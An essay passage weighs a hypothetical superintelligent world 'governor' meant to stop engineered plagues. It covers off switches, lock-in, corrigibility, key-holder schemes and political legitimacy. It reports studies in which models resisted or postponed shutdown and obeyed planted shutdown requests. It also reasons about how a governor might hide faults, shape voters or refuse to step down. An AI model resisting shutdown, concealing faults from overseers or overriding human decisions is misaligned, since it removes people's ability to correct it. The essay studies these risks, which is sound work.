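However carefully its makers worked, a governor might have a fault that nobody had foreseen, and people would then want to correct it or switch it off. Without an off switch, its errors would be permanent. But anyone who gained control of the switch could use it too, and a group planning a plague would need the governor out of action for only a few days.

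Today's AI agents face a small version of this dilemma. Their operators want them to stop when told to, but to ignore fake orders that attackers hide in files. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on both in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted shutdown requests into records of agents working on computing tasks, and in separate runs they planted a request in data the agent would read. The agents could not check who had sent a request.

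| Model | Failed to comply with a genuine request | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Gemini usually stopped for both its operators and impostors. Qwen never stopped for an impostor but ignored its operators almost half the time. DeepSeek did fairly well on both tests, so the trade-off between obeying operators and resisting impostors is not absolute, though 32 planted requests per model is a small sample.

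The researchers also ran the genuine requests with a tool that let agents check a digital signature. Fable 5's failure rate on these tasks fell from 23 percent to zero. A governor could check signatures too, but a signature shows only that somebody used the right key, not that the key's owner was acting freely. Attackers would therefore target the people who held the keys.

### Why an AI regime could last

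The danger of having no switch depends on how long a regime could survive. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI could remove most of the causes that have brought down governments. The argument assumes only artificial general intelligence (AGI), not superintelligence. AGI here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

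First, a regime with AGI could preserve its goals exactly. A text records only part of what its writers meant, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology. The regime could instead store a whole artificial mind that understood its goals and consult it about new cases. It could keep copies in many places and replace any that were damaged. If each of nine copies independently had a 1 percent chance of corruption between checks, the chance that most would be corrupt at once would be about one in 80 million.

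Second, it could keep its AI agents loyal. Agents learn from their work, and learning might change their goals. The regime could reset them often to a tested state, have less experienced copies supervise them, and start fresh copies of the original mind for difficult decisions. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares using these fresh copies to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means.

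Third, it could enforce its goals. Loyal AIs would do every essential job, so soldiers could not mutiny and workers could not bring the regime down by striking. It could also assign one AI to watch each person. Forethought estimates that in 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. That is about $88,000 a year for each person watched, some 600 times the $140 that Bostrom allowed for his Panopticon. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. At those rates, the gap would close in 11 to 36 years.

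Forethought concludes that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Forethought is confident that the institution could preserve information and resist attack, but less sure that people could give AI agents the right goals and keep them from drifting. It is especially confident that the institution could last for millions of years on Earth, because a regime could avoid most change by halting all progress.

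They say much less about how likely anyone is to build such a regime. They point out that some rulers have wanted lasting influence, and that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will eventually enter one. But they also think it possible that almost nobody would choose to create an institution that its creators could not change later. MacAskill goes further and thinks it reasonably likely that events in our lifetimes will shape the very long-term future.

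In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson points out that software is immortal too, yet its values often change and it "consistently rots". He doubts that an AI would keep its values in a separate part of its mind that learning couldn't affect. Perfect copying doesn't answer this objection, because it protects stored data but doesn't prevent learning from changing the values.

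Forethought accepts that point, and its most extreme remedy is to stop the learning. A regime afraid of drift could ban philosophy and, if necessary, new technology. This remedy would work badly for a governor, which has to learn new science to recognize new weapons. The governor could remove that need by stopping everyone else's research too, but that would be the permanent stagnation that Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe.

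### The case against permanent rule

Bostrom acknowledges that global governance could create a world order with a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, that government might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live.

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote in a 2005 Econlib post that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last very long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let its people return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. Caplan therefore sees succession as the key to how long such a regime lasts. An AI governing the whole world would have no foreign armies to fear and would never need a successor.

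Forethought cites Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. This is evidence against putting so much weight on succession, since it suggests that most dictators lose power for other reasons, such as coups. The finding is not very reassuring here, because a governor with loyal AI soldiers would not have to fear a coup either.

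In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Caplan (2008) estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last a thousand years or more. When he quoted the passage on Econlib (2008) that August, he added that anyone the chapter made afraid for their own future was taking him too seriously.

The 5 percent is a guess, as Caplan himself said. It covers all possible futures, including those in which no world government forms, so it is not the chance that a governor would turn totalitarian. His argument implies that totalitarianism would be more likely once the world had united.

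Caplan also warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for a world government, and that "unification itself is the greater threat". He thinks the history of totalitarianism shows that people underrate moderation and inaction. Countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich gradually, while many that declared total war on it starved. The comparison with poverty is only partly convincing, because a country can notice that its economic policy is failing and change course, but a single release of an engineered plague might leave no time to learn.

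Supporters of a governor can reply that some lock-in protects good institutions, and that keeping every option open would leave permanent tyranny possible. Forethought suggests that people might want to make basic human rights permanent, and that some stability may be necessary to stop anyone from locking in bad values later.

Germany's constitution, to take a modest example, forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, but leaves the German people free to adopt a new constitution. Courts, voters and neighbouring countries can object if a government misreads those protections. Under a governor, a single mind might both interpret and enforce the rules.

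Forethought therefore sees promise in an institution that resists all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A governor of this kind could resist terrorists for centuries and still leave when people voted it out. Its designers would have to decide who could remove it and how.

### Fixed terms and renewals

Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny leaves when the children have grown up. He called the 200-year term "somewhat arbitrary". A term that long would do little to correct mistakes, since an error made in the governor's first year could last until the term ended.

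The closest precedent is the dictator of the Roman Republic, whom the Romans appointed in emergencies for no more than six months. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) gives the example of Cincinnatus, who took the office in 458 BC, ended a military crisis in sixteen days and immediately resigned. Rost points out that such a dictator was not vastly more capable than other Romans, shared their expectation that he would step down, and would have suffered for refusing. Those restraints later failed. Sulla became dictator without a time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar for life in 44 BC.

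A governor with a fixed term might likewise refuse to leave when it ended, perhaps because it sincerely believed that the danger had not passed. Signs beforehand could include reinterpreting the clause about handing over power, discouraging work on its successor, or reporting growing threats as the date approached, although those threats might be real. A fixed term could also fail even if the governor kept its promise to leave, because attackers would know years in advance when protection might lapse.

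In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes instead that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson held that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. A modern example is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. MacAskill thinks the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. He adds that the limit could be an amount of computation instead of a number of years, which would make sense if AI can do a century's thinking in a year.

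Most constitutions leave a bad ruler in place until enough people act together, but a governor that needed renewal would lose power unless enough people acted to keep it. Requiring renewal helps against a bad governor, but it makes the protection against mass destruction fragile. If each renewal had a 90 percent chance of success, the chance of all of the first ten succeeding would be 35 percent.

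Renewals could also become a formality. MacAskill describes a regime that is secure for ten years, uses that time to secure itself for another twenty, and then uses those twenty to gain another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Rost describes a gentler version in which legislatures see how well a superintelligent authority performs and keep giving it more work. Every step is democratic, but eventually no human institution can do the work without it.

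The best warning sign would be the condition of the agencies that are supposed to take over. If they had lost their staff and skills, a vote against renewal would no longer be a real option. People could test the agencies by suspending the governor in one region for a year, but a plague that began there would spread to other regions.

### Key-holders and votes

The power to switch the governor off could instead be divided among several people or governments. Suppose nine of them hold keys, and attackers have a 10 percent chance of bribing or coercing each one. If the governor goes wrong, each holder has a 70 percent chance of realizing it. The last column shows the result if the governor hides its fault well enough to reduce that chance to 20 percent. These figures are illustrative and assume that the holders are independent of one another.

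| Keys needed to switch it off | Chance that attackers get enough keys | Chance that holders remove a bad governor | The same, if it hides its fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 61% | over 99.9% | 87% |
| 3 of 9 | 5% | 99.6% | 26% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 90% | 2% |
| 9 of 9 | one in a billion | 4% | less than one in a million |

Requiring five keys works well as long as the holders can see what the governor is doing. Attackers would almost never get enough keys, and the holders would usually remove a bad governor, so the dilemma is less absolute than it first appears.

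But a governor that ran the world's surveillance could conceal a great deal. The nine holders would not really be independent either, since one false report could mislead them all and one powerful state might threaten several at once. If attackers did get enough keys, the first sign might be that the governor stopped working. Concealment by the governor would be harder to notice. One sign would be a growing gap between the holders' reports and what ordinary people said about their lives, so it would help to choose some holders who did not get their information from the governor.

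A worldwide vote would be much harder for attackers to capture. If removal required the votes of two-thirds of all adults, a terrorist group would have to persuade or coerce billions of people. Goertzel's Nanny only has to predict what a strong majority would oppose, so an actual vote would be a better safeguard. But a vote would be slow, and somebody would have to protect it from fraud. The governor would be best able to do that, but it could not credibly guard a vote on its own removal.

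The governor could also influence what voters wanted. MacAskill expects people under a dictator with advanced AI would probably support the regime sincerely, because the regime would have designed them to. An overwhelming vote of confidence could therefore mean either that the governor ruled well or that it had shaped its voters. Better evidence would be whether its critics could publish freely, and whether it had ever lost a smaller vote and accepted the result.

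### Corrigibility

All these designs settle who may order the governor to stop, but they work only if the governor is corrigible. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the original definition by Nate Soares and colleagues, under which a corrigible AI:

- tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
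- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a theorem that shows why keeping this power might be hard. It concerns an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or stop others from pressing it. Under six assumptions about how the agent chooses, it will block the button if it prefers what it expects to happen while it stays on, and press the button if it prefers what it expects after shutdown. A governor that sincerely wanted to protect people would have a reason to resist shutdown, because it would expect shutdown to let plagues through.

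Thorstad thinks such arguments need substantial further assumptions to show that a dangerous AI would be hard to shut down. For instance, Thornley assumes that the agent doesn't care whether anyone has interfered with the shutdown button, only about what happens afterwards, but an agent might care about both. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat the disgusting things he finds on walks but drops them when asked. Thorstad also argues that an AI that values human welfare would have reason to accept shutdown if its actions were about to cause a catastrophe.

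That second point is less reassuring if the governor's values are slightly wrong, because it would not believe that its own actions were the catastrophe and might well believe that switching it off would cause one.

Russell's proposal to keep an AI uncertain about what people want could help here. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains that such a system has much less reason to resist correction, because its idea of the goal might be wrong. To see when this works, suppose a governor thinks a plan will do one unit of good with probability p and one unit of harm otherwise. It can act at once, or let people approve or veto the plan. People judge wrongly with probability e, and a veto leaves things as they were.

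value of acting at once = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

value of letting people decide = p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e

Letting people decide is better only if e is smaller than 1 − p, meaning people must be wrong less often than the governor expects to be. A governor that is 60 percent sure of its plan should defer to people who err less than 40 percent of the time, but one that is 99 percent sure should defer only if they err less than 1 percent of the time. A superintelligence might often be that sure and usually be right, but it would then have no reason to defer on the rare occasions when it was confident and wrong.

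Some current models have avoided being shut down in experiments. Thorstad reviews a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Google DeepMind researchers later eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining exactly how to comply. Thorstad concludes that clear instructions solve much of the problem.

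Biyani and colleagues found that models still sometimes resist an order even when it is clear and they can verify it. In 63,000 tests with the signature tool, models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 percent of cases, depending on the type of task. Some refused or carried on after the tool confirmed the order was genuine. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it. A governor protecting the world would always have unfinished work, so it could always have a similar reason to postpone a shutdown, even though such a delay is no sign of a desire for power.

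The theory is unsettled too. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), no one yet knows how to design an agent that stays indifferent to correction. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that repeated interruptions need not distort what an AI learns, but only for certain learning algorithms and only in the long run. The AI researcher Paul Christiano is more optimistic, though no one has yet shown whether he is right. He argues that training an AI to defer to people could make it want to remain correctable, so that it would help fix its own lapses, and small errors would shrink over time.

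*The Law of Stop* (2026) concludes that regulators should limit in advance what an AI has permission to do and rely on outside controls that work whether or not it cooperates. This is sensible for today's agents, whose operators can cut off their network access. It would not work for a governor, because any outside control strong enough to restrain the governor would be the kind of rival power it exists to prevent.

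That leaves the governor's own willingness to accept correction. Rost points out that requiring a superintelligence to have that willingness restates the problem of giving it good values. He allows that it might choose to remain correctable to keep people's trust. People would then be relying on it never to change its mind.

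## Judging whether its rule could be legitimate

Even a governor that works, means well and would accept correction might wrong the people it rules, because being good at ruling doesn't give anyone a right to rule. The philosopher David Estlund divides that right into two parts in *Democratic Authority* (2007). Authority is the moral power to create duties by giving commands. Legitimacy is the moral permission to issue and enforce commands, and it depends on the process that produced them.

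If the governor orders a biologist to open her freezer, she has a duty to obey only if the governor has authority, and it may force the freezer open only if it has legitimacy. A governor with enough robots could enforce its orders even if nobody felt a duty to obey, so most of the dispute is about whether it may use force.

### Whether the best ruler has a right to rule

Plato wanted the wisest and most public-spirited people to govern, and called them Guardians. In *On Democracy*, the American political scientist Robert Dahl (1998) considered guardianship the main rival to democracy throughout history. Its advocates can agree that everyone's interests count equally. They claim only that some people know much better how to serve those interests, and point out that we already trust doctors and pilots with our lives.

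Dahl answered that a patient who takes a doctor's advice still decides whether to have the treatment. He also thought private choices were a poor model for government, because governments enforce their decisions with prison and sometimes death. He wanted experts to advise rather than rule.

He also doubted that there could be experts in governing, because policy involves moral trade-offs as well as facts. In a lecture in Chile, *Las armas nucleares* (1985), he tested this view on nuclear weapons, a risk close to the one the governor is meant to prevent. He imagined two strategies. The first has a good chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but if war came, nearly every American would die. The second is less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill only about a quarter of the population.

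If the chance of war is 5 percent under the first strategy and 20 percent under the second, the expected number of deaths is the same. A superintelligence could probably estimate those chances much better than any general, but the choice would still depend on whether the death of everyone is more than four times as bad as the death of a quarter of the population. The governor would face similar questions whenever it decided how many innocent people to detain to make a plague less likely.

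Some of Dahl's other objections apply mainly to humans. He cited expert blunders, such as the American decision to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union did the same, and arms control became harder. He also relied on Lord Acton's warning that power corrupts, which may not hold for an AI. His objection to the permanence of guardianship applies better to an AI. Unlike voters, people who accept guardians cannot take back the authority they give up. Dahl saw revolution as their only remaining recourse, but a revolution against the governor would fail.

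He added that under perfect guardians, only the guardians would be free to help make the laws. People would lose less of that freedom under a governor that dealt only with mass destruction, since they could still legislate on everything else.

Estlund's objection applies even to a ruler with no failings. He accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them the right to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls inferring authority from knowledge the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may operate because the patient consents, but few people have ever consented to their government.

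Estlund thinks that a justification for political power must be acceptable to every qualified point of view, including some mistaken ones. Even if the pope really knew God's will, the state could not use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists. But the objections of people who want to dominate others don't qualify, so a would-be mass murderer couldn't veto the governor.

The economist Bryan Caplan challenged this view in a 2006 online debate at Cato Unbound. Estlund had conceded in *On Bosses* that there can be legitimate bosses, but said that knowing best is not enough to make someone a legitimate boss. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that knowing best is a much better reason to put someone in charge than having more people on their side. He also suspected that using the test of general acceptability to defend democracy came close to assuming democracy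 from the start.

Estlund answers the first point in his book. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to find the truth. He doesn't defend democracy by numbers or fairness alone, since a coin toss is also fair. On his account, democracy must do better than chance and be the most accurate of the procedures that all qualified points of view can accept, even if a more accurate procedure is available.

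The governor could fail this standard because sensible people could doubt its benevolence. Such doubts would be reasonable today, since developers have already misjudged the motives of much simpler models. Better tests could make the doubts less reasonable, so legitimacy depends partly on technical progress. But a pacifist could trust the governor's intentions and still think it wrong to kill a suspect before an attack, and better tests would not resolve that objection.

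Estlund also raises the possibility that some circumstances can cancel a refusal, just as a threat can cancel consent. This could support the governor's claim to legitimacy. It might apply to a man who refuses all inspection of a home laboratory that could start a pandemic. It is less clear that it applies to someone who accepts inspection but objects to this particular inspector.

### Reasons that citizens can understand

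The American philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. He also held that officials must be able to justify their use of power with reasons open to everyone, which he called public reason. Rost, whose 2026 paper applies theories of government to superintelligence, separates two ways an AI could fail this requirement. Its reasoning might be opaque because people lack the tools to inspect it, which better engineering could fix. Or its reasoning might be incomprehensible, so that people could inspect every step and still not follow it, whereas a diligent reader can follow even a judge's 200-page opinion.

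Rost expects that people usually won't understand the AI's reasoning, because an AI limited to reasoning they can follow would lose much of its advantage. This seems too strong for the governor's everyday work, since people can often check an answer they could not have found themselves. The governor might need superhuman intelligence to pick one suspicious kitchen out of a billion, but once it had found a vial of modified smallpox there, an ordinary laboratory could confirm the find.

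Secrecy could be harder to overcome. If a governor restricted common ingredients because someone could make a plague from them, it could not explain why without publishing the recipe, even if a schoolchild could understand the reason. A panel of scientists and judges could review such cases in private, as some courts do with classified evidence. Everyone else would have to trust the panel, and its members would become targets for anyone who wanted the recipe.

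The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas would object for a different reason, because he held that legitimate law comes from discussion among free and equal citizens. Even a governor that explained itself perfectly would not be one of those citizens, and its rules would not come from their discussion.

### The kind master

A slave whose master is gentle may go through life without a beating or even a harsh order. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues that the slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and only his goodwill prevents it. Pettit calls this condition domination and defines freedom as its absence. In his view, a state avoids dominating its citizens only if they share control over it equally.

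The governor would be an extreme case of a kind master. A promise never to abuse its power would not help, since keeping it would depend on the same goodwill. Bostrom writes that even without abuse, such power could make people guarded and conventional if they believe that everything they say and do is on record, and could take away the anonymity that protects those with unpopular beliefs or unusual lives.

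Advocates can answer in Pettit's own terms that a governor would replace millions of potential dominators with one. If anyone could make a plague in a kitchen, every stranger would have unchecked power over everyone else's life. Pettit condemns domination by private people as well as by states, and one of his main reasons for having a state is to protect citizens from each other.

Existing governments also hold power that the people it threatens do not control. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, an article on nuclear weapons and democracy, argues that nuclear war is too fast and destructive for adequate democratic control, and that the public exercising such control could never be inclusive enough. People in a targeted city cannot vote in the country whose weapons are aimed at them. A governor that disarmed all nine nuclear states would end that form of domination.

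The exchange would still be bad by Pettit's standard if nobody could control the governor. Private attackers are many and dangerous, but the police can arrest them and laws can restrict their materials. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* also holds that governments could make nuclear policy much more democratic, even if never fully democratic. Comparable reforms would not work on the governor unless it accepted them.

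### Security and service as grounds for obedience

Hobbes would have considered much of this irrelevant. He thought that people who could be killed at any moment had little use for other freedoms, and that even a promise made out of fear is binding. On his view, someone who submitted to the governor only because the alternative was a plague would still owe it obedience.

Hobbes thought that people accept a sovereign in order to protect themselves, so nobody can give up the right to resist death, wounds or imprisonment. An innocent person whom the governor mistook for a plotter would therefore do no wrong by fighting back or running away. But Hobbes asks so little of a ruler that the governor would also do no wrong by catching him.

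Bostrom makes a more modest case. He thinks even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. Likewise, someone who values living in a sovereign state might reasonably prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust. He set his threshold for devastation high enough that preventing it would outweigh reasonable objections to measures like these.

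This reply comes closest to meeting Estlund's test, because it addresses the people most likely to object and appeals to something they also value. But it depends on the words "truly necessary". People who think filters, vaccines and DNA screening are enough can reject the governor without undervaluing safety. Bostrom notes that stabilizing the world does not necessarily require "fully legitimate means", since one superpower could impose a solution in an emergency. His argument can show that a governor would be useful without showing that it has a right to rule.

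*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) looks for policies that people with very different values would have reason to favour in a world with superintelligence. One is to work harder on preventing catastrophic failures of coordination, which could involve favouring a path that gives some actor enough power to stabilize the world if necessary. Wide agreement that preventing these failures deserves more effort would help an advocate of a nearly omnipotent governor, but it would not settle who should hold the power, and people with different values are likely to disagree about that most of all.

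The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority is probably the governor's best defence. It holds that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. Nearly everyone has reason to avoid starting or spreading a plague, and a superintelligence would know much better than they do how to avoid it. Its authority could therefore be legitimate even if they didn't understand its reasoning. This defence also limits the governor's authority, because its good advice about viruses gives people no reason to obey it on marriage or taxes.

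According to Rost, Raz limits this argument to cases in which people can judge the authority's record for themselves. That would be difficult with the governor, because its main achievement would be an absence of disasters, and disasters would be rare anyway. A quiet period would therefore prove little. In the most pessimistic case of Sotos's model, with an attack or accident about every 56 years, the chance of 50 quiet years without any governor is about 41 percent. If the interval is 560 years, the chance is about 91 percent.

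After 50 quiet years, someone who initially thought the governor equally likely to be perfect or useless would be 71 percent confident that it was perfect in the first case, but only 52 percent confident in the second. Plots it had stopped would be better evidence, provided outsiders could examine the suspects and the seized materials. Rost adds that a superintelligence could anticipate and shape the measures people used to judge it.

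Other philosophers doubt that Raz's argument can support political authority even when a record exists. Daniel Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* argues that citizens in a diverse society either have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different ones, so no single expert gains authority over them all. Fabienne Peter's *Political Authority and Expertise* discusses Stephen Darwall's objection that Raz doesn't separate expertise clearly enough from authority. For example, a saver who ignores a good financial adviser is foolish, but she doesn't wrong the adviser. The governor has a stronger case for authority than the adviser, because a person who ignores a rule about pathogens may kill other people.

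Another defence treats the ruler as a trustee. Parents and trustees can have authority over people who never chose them, as long as they act in those people's interest. Evan Fox-Decent bases the state's authority on this kind of relationship, which lawyers call fiduciary. Rost finds this theory the most favourable to a limited AI ruler, since it requires neither consent nor superior wisdom. But the arrangement must remain revocable, and somebody must be able to judge whether the trustee is doing its job. Nobody could remove the governor against its will, the way a court can remove a dishonest trustee. The people in its care would also never catch up with it, the way children catch up with their parents.

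### Rost's six tests

Rost combines many of these ideas into six tests and applies them to an AI with much less power than the governor. His imagined AI is superintelligent but has authority in only one field, such as monitoring existential risks. People can override or dissolve it and must regularly renew its mandate. He also assumes it tries to do its job. He tries each test on an existing institution before applying it to the AI.

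| Test | Existing institution | What limits it | Result for the superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending | Judges may consult the score but must decide for themselves | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Central banks | Public targets, questioning by legislators, replaceable leaders | Depends on technical progress |
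| Corrigibility | The Roman dictator | A six-month term and pressure from other Romans | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | The European Commission | Courts, the European Parliament and member states | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Limited scope | The EU's "yellow card" | National parliaments can force a review of a draft law | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Extra layers of supervision, still weakly enforced | Fails, but better design might help |

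The AI fails four of the six tests for structural reasons, so it would fail them however it was built. Independent reviewers might keep its mandate narrow, and several AIs checking each other might avoid a single point of failure. Rost thinks no redesign of the institution can repair the other two failures. Political theory does not explain how people could accept reasons they cannot follow, or control a ruler that permanently outclasses them. The governor would do worse than Rost's AI, which has a human override, because the governor must be able to defeat any rival.

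His comparison with central banks shows which checks are missing. Few voters could set an interest rate, and elected politicians deliberately leave that to specialists. But legislators can compare inflation with the bank's target, question the bank's leaders with help from their own economists, and replace those leaders. These checks are partly independent, so leaders who explain their decisions badly may still have to answer for the results.

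Under a superintelligence, all the checks would depend on the same ability to judge its work. If three independent checks each miss a serious fault 20 percent of the time, all three would miss it in less than 1 percent of cases. But if they were all based on the same misunderstanding, they could all miss it in as many as 20 percent.

Limits on scope are weak even among human institutions. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected to a proposed EU law on the right to strike, triggering the first "yellow card", which required the Commission to review the proposal but not to withdraw it. The Commission did withdraw it, but said the reason was a lack of support among member governments. Rost expects an AI's mandate to grow when the AI exceeds its powers in a crisis, succeeds, and gets approval afterwards.

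### Whether rulers and ruled must be equally intelligent

Rost's results rest on a claim that he thinks political theory has always taken for granted: government works only if rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. He calls this condition cognitive comparability. Rawls's theory requires citizens who can follow an argument, Pettit's requires citizens who can recognize arbitrary interference, and Raz's requires citizens who can judge an authority's record.

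Rost recognizes that this can look circular, because he takes his tests from democratic and republican theory and applies them to something he has defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that the tests are not rigged, since they give varied results for existing institutions. That shows that the tests distinguish between human institutions, but not that they are fair to a different kind of ruler. His better reply is to ask, for each failure, whether the fault lies in the AI or in the theory.

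The claim seems partly right. Most citizens could not check a central bank's models, so legitimate government can't require every citizen to match the experts. It seems to require that somebody independent of the ruler can check the ruler's work and that the public has reason to trust the checker. A parent is far more capable than a baby, and we accept the parent's authority partly because other adults can step in. With a superintelligent ruler, nobody of comparable ability could step in, unless other AIs could play that role.

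Domination also depends more on power than on intelligence, which is why a dull tyrant with an army can dominate brilliant subjects. A superintelligence without power would not dominate the people it advised, provided they could really refuse its advice and switch it off. But a sufficiently intelligent adviser could persuade people to give it power. Still, the domination argument is much stronger against an AI that rules than against a human authority that uses AI to find threats, as judges use COMPAS.

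Dahl's conclusion needs a similar correction. He rejected guardianship because no adults are so clearly better qualified than others that they should have final authority. A superintelligence could be that much better qualified on nearly every factual matter. The case against its rule would then depend on the value of self-government, the moral choices that knowledge cannot settle, and the lack of any reliable way to remove it.

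### Who decides which risks to accept

In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2024) warn that attempts to prevent an existential catastrophe can do great harm, which they call response risk. In what Cremer and Kemp call the "Stomp Reflex", governments often respond to threats by taking emergency powers that weaken public control and outlast the emergency. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and the Act came to support a vast surveillance network. The threat of nuclear war was the reason for giving the president sole power to launch nuclear weapons.

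Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters which found that the more emergency provisions a government used, the more people died, even after allowing for the severity and size of the disaster. This suggests that the provisions do harm, but governments may also use more of them when the response is already going badly. Cremer and Kemp's point about who creates the danger is more relevant to the governor. They name military establishments, large technology companies and powerful states as the main makers of catastrophic technology, and these are also the bodies most likely to run the surveillance.

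They single out Bostrom's freedom tags as a proposal that some people would find appealing and others appalling. They think a small, unrepresentative group of scholars should not decide which reaction counts. They want citizens' assemblies to deliberate on such policies and a wider public to approve them. They argue that large, varied groups make fewer mistakes than a wise few, and that voters tend to be more cautious than their governments about risks such as nuclear war.

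The claim about groups may not hold when they are compared with a superintelligence. Rost notes that the research behind it concerns people who think in broadly similar ways, and leaves open whether their variety could offset the advantages of a different kind of mind. But the argument for consulting the public doesn't depend on that claim, because people can be the right ones to decide how much privacy to give up for safety even if an AI would predict the consequences better.

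An assembly could not vote on every suspected case, but it could decide in advance what the governor may search, how many wrongful detentions to tolerate and which methods it may never use. If Cremer and Kemp are right about public caution, that caution could lead people to accept or reject the governor, since they may fear both an engineered plague and a ruler they cannot remove.

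## Weighing the danger removed against the danger created

A governor could stop somebody from destroying civilization, but it might turn out to be hostile once it rules the world. A short calculation shows how likely a hostile governor can be before installing one does more harm than good.

### A break-even test

Let r0 be the chance of devastation over the next 50 years without a governor, r1 the chance with a good one, and h the chance that the governor turns out to be hostile. "Hostile" covers any governor whose rule is a disaster, whether its makers gave it bad goals or a dictator captured it. Let c be how bad a hostile governor is compared with devastation, so that c = 1 means equally bad. Then:

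expected harm without a governor = r0

expected harm with a governor = h × c + (1 − h) × r1

The second figure is smaller only if:

h < (r0 − r1) / (c − r1)

In Sotos's survival model, r0 = 1 − (1 − P)^(50E). The table sets E to his figure of 179,765 authors and assumes that a good governor stops 99.7 percent of attempts.

| Case | r0 | r1 | Tolerable chance of a hostile governor if c = 1 | The same if c = 10 |
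|---|---|---|---|---|
| P is one in ten million | 59% | 0.3% | 59% | 5.9% |
| P is one in a billion | 0.9% | 0.003% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| P is one in ten million, but weaker remedies cut the yearly risk by 90% | 8.6% | 0.3% | 8% | 0.8% |

These are illustrations, not forecasts, because the model describes a world after a discovery that nobody has made. The tolerable chance is only the point at which people would be no better off with a governor than without one, so a sensible person would want much better odds before accepting one.

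### What moves the result

The first two rows differ only in P, which nobody can measure well. Sotos suspected that human nature may make it impossible to get P below one in a billion. If he is right, the second row is close to the best case, but this is his judgment about people, not a measurement. The tolerable chance also depends on E. Sotos imagined hospitals employing a million people to write custom viruses that treat cancer. With that many capable people and P at one in a billion, the tolerable chance rises from 0.9 percent to about 5 percent.

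How well weaker remedies work can matter as much as P. The third row has the same P as the first, but the tolerable chance is a seventh as large. Three independent barriers that each stop 70 percent of attempts would reduce it to about 2 percent. An advocate of a governor therefore has to show both that attackers are common and that filters, vaccines and DNA screening would fail to stop most of them.

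Nobody has a good estimate of h either. The closest published figure may be one from Caplan. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, quotes him. He puts the chance of a long-lasting world totalitarian government at 5 percent, dropping to 0.1 percent if the number of countries does not decrease and rising to 25 percent if only one remains. These are guesses about human governments, but if 25 percent were also right for an AI governor, installing one would be worthwhile in the first case and a serious mistake in the other two.

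Trying to install a governor could also start a war. If that war would be as bad as devastation, a 1 percent chance of it rules out even a perfect governor when P is one in a billion. In the third case, a 5 percent chance of war lowers the tolerable chance of a hostile governor from about 8 to 3.5 percent.

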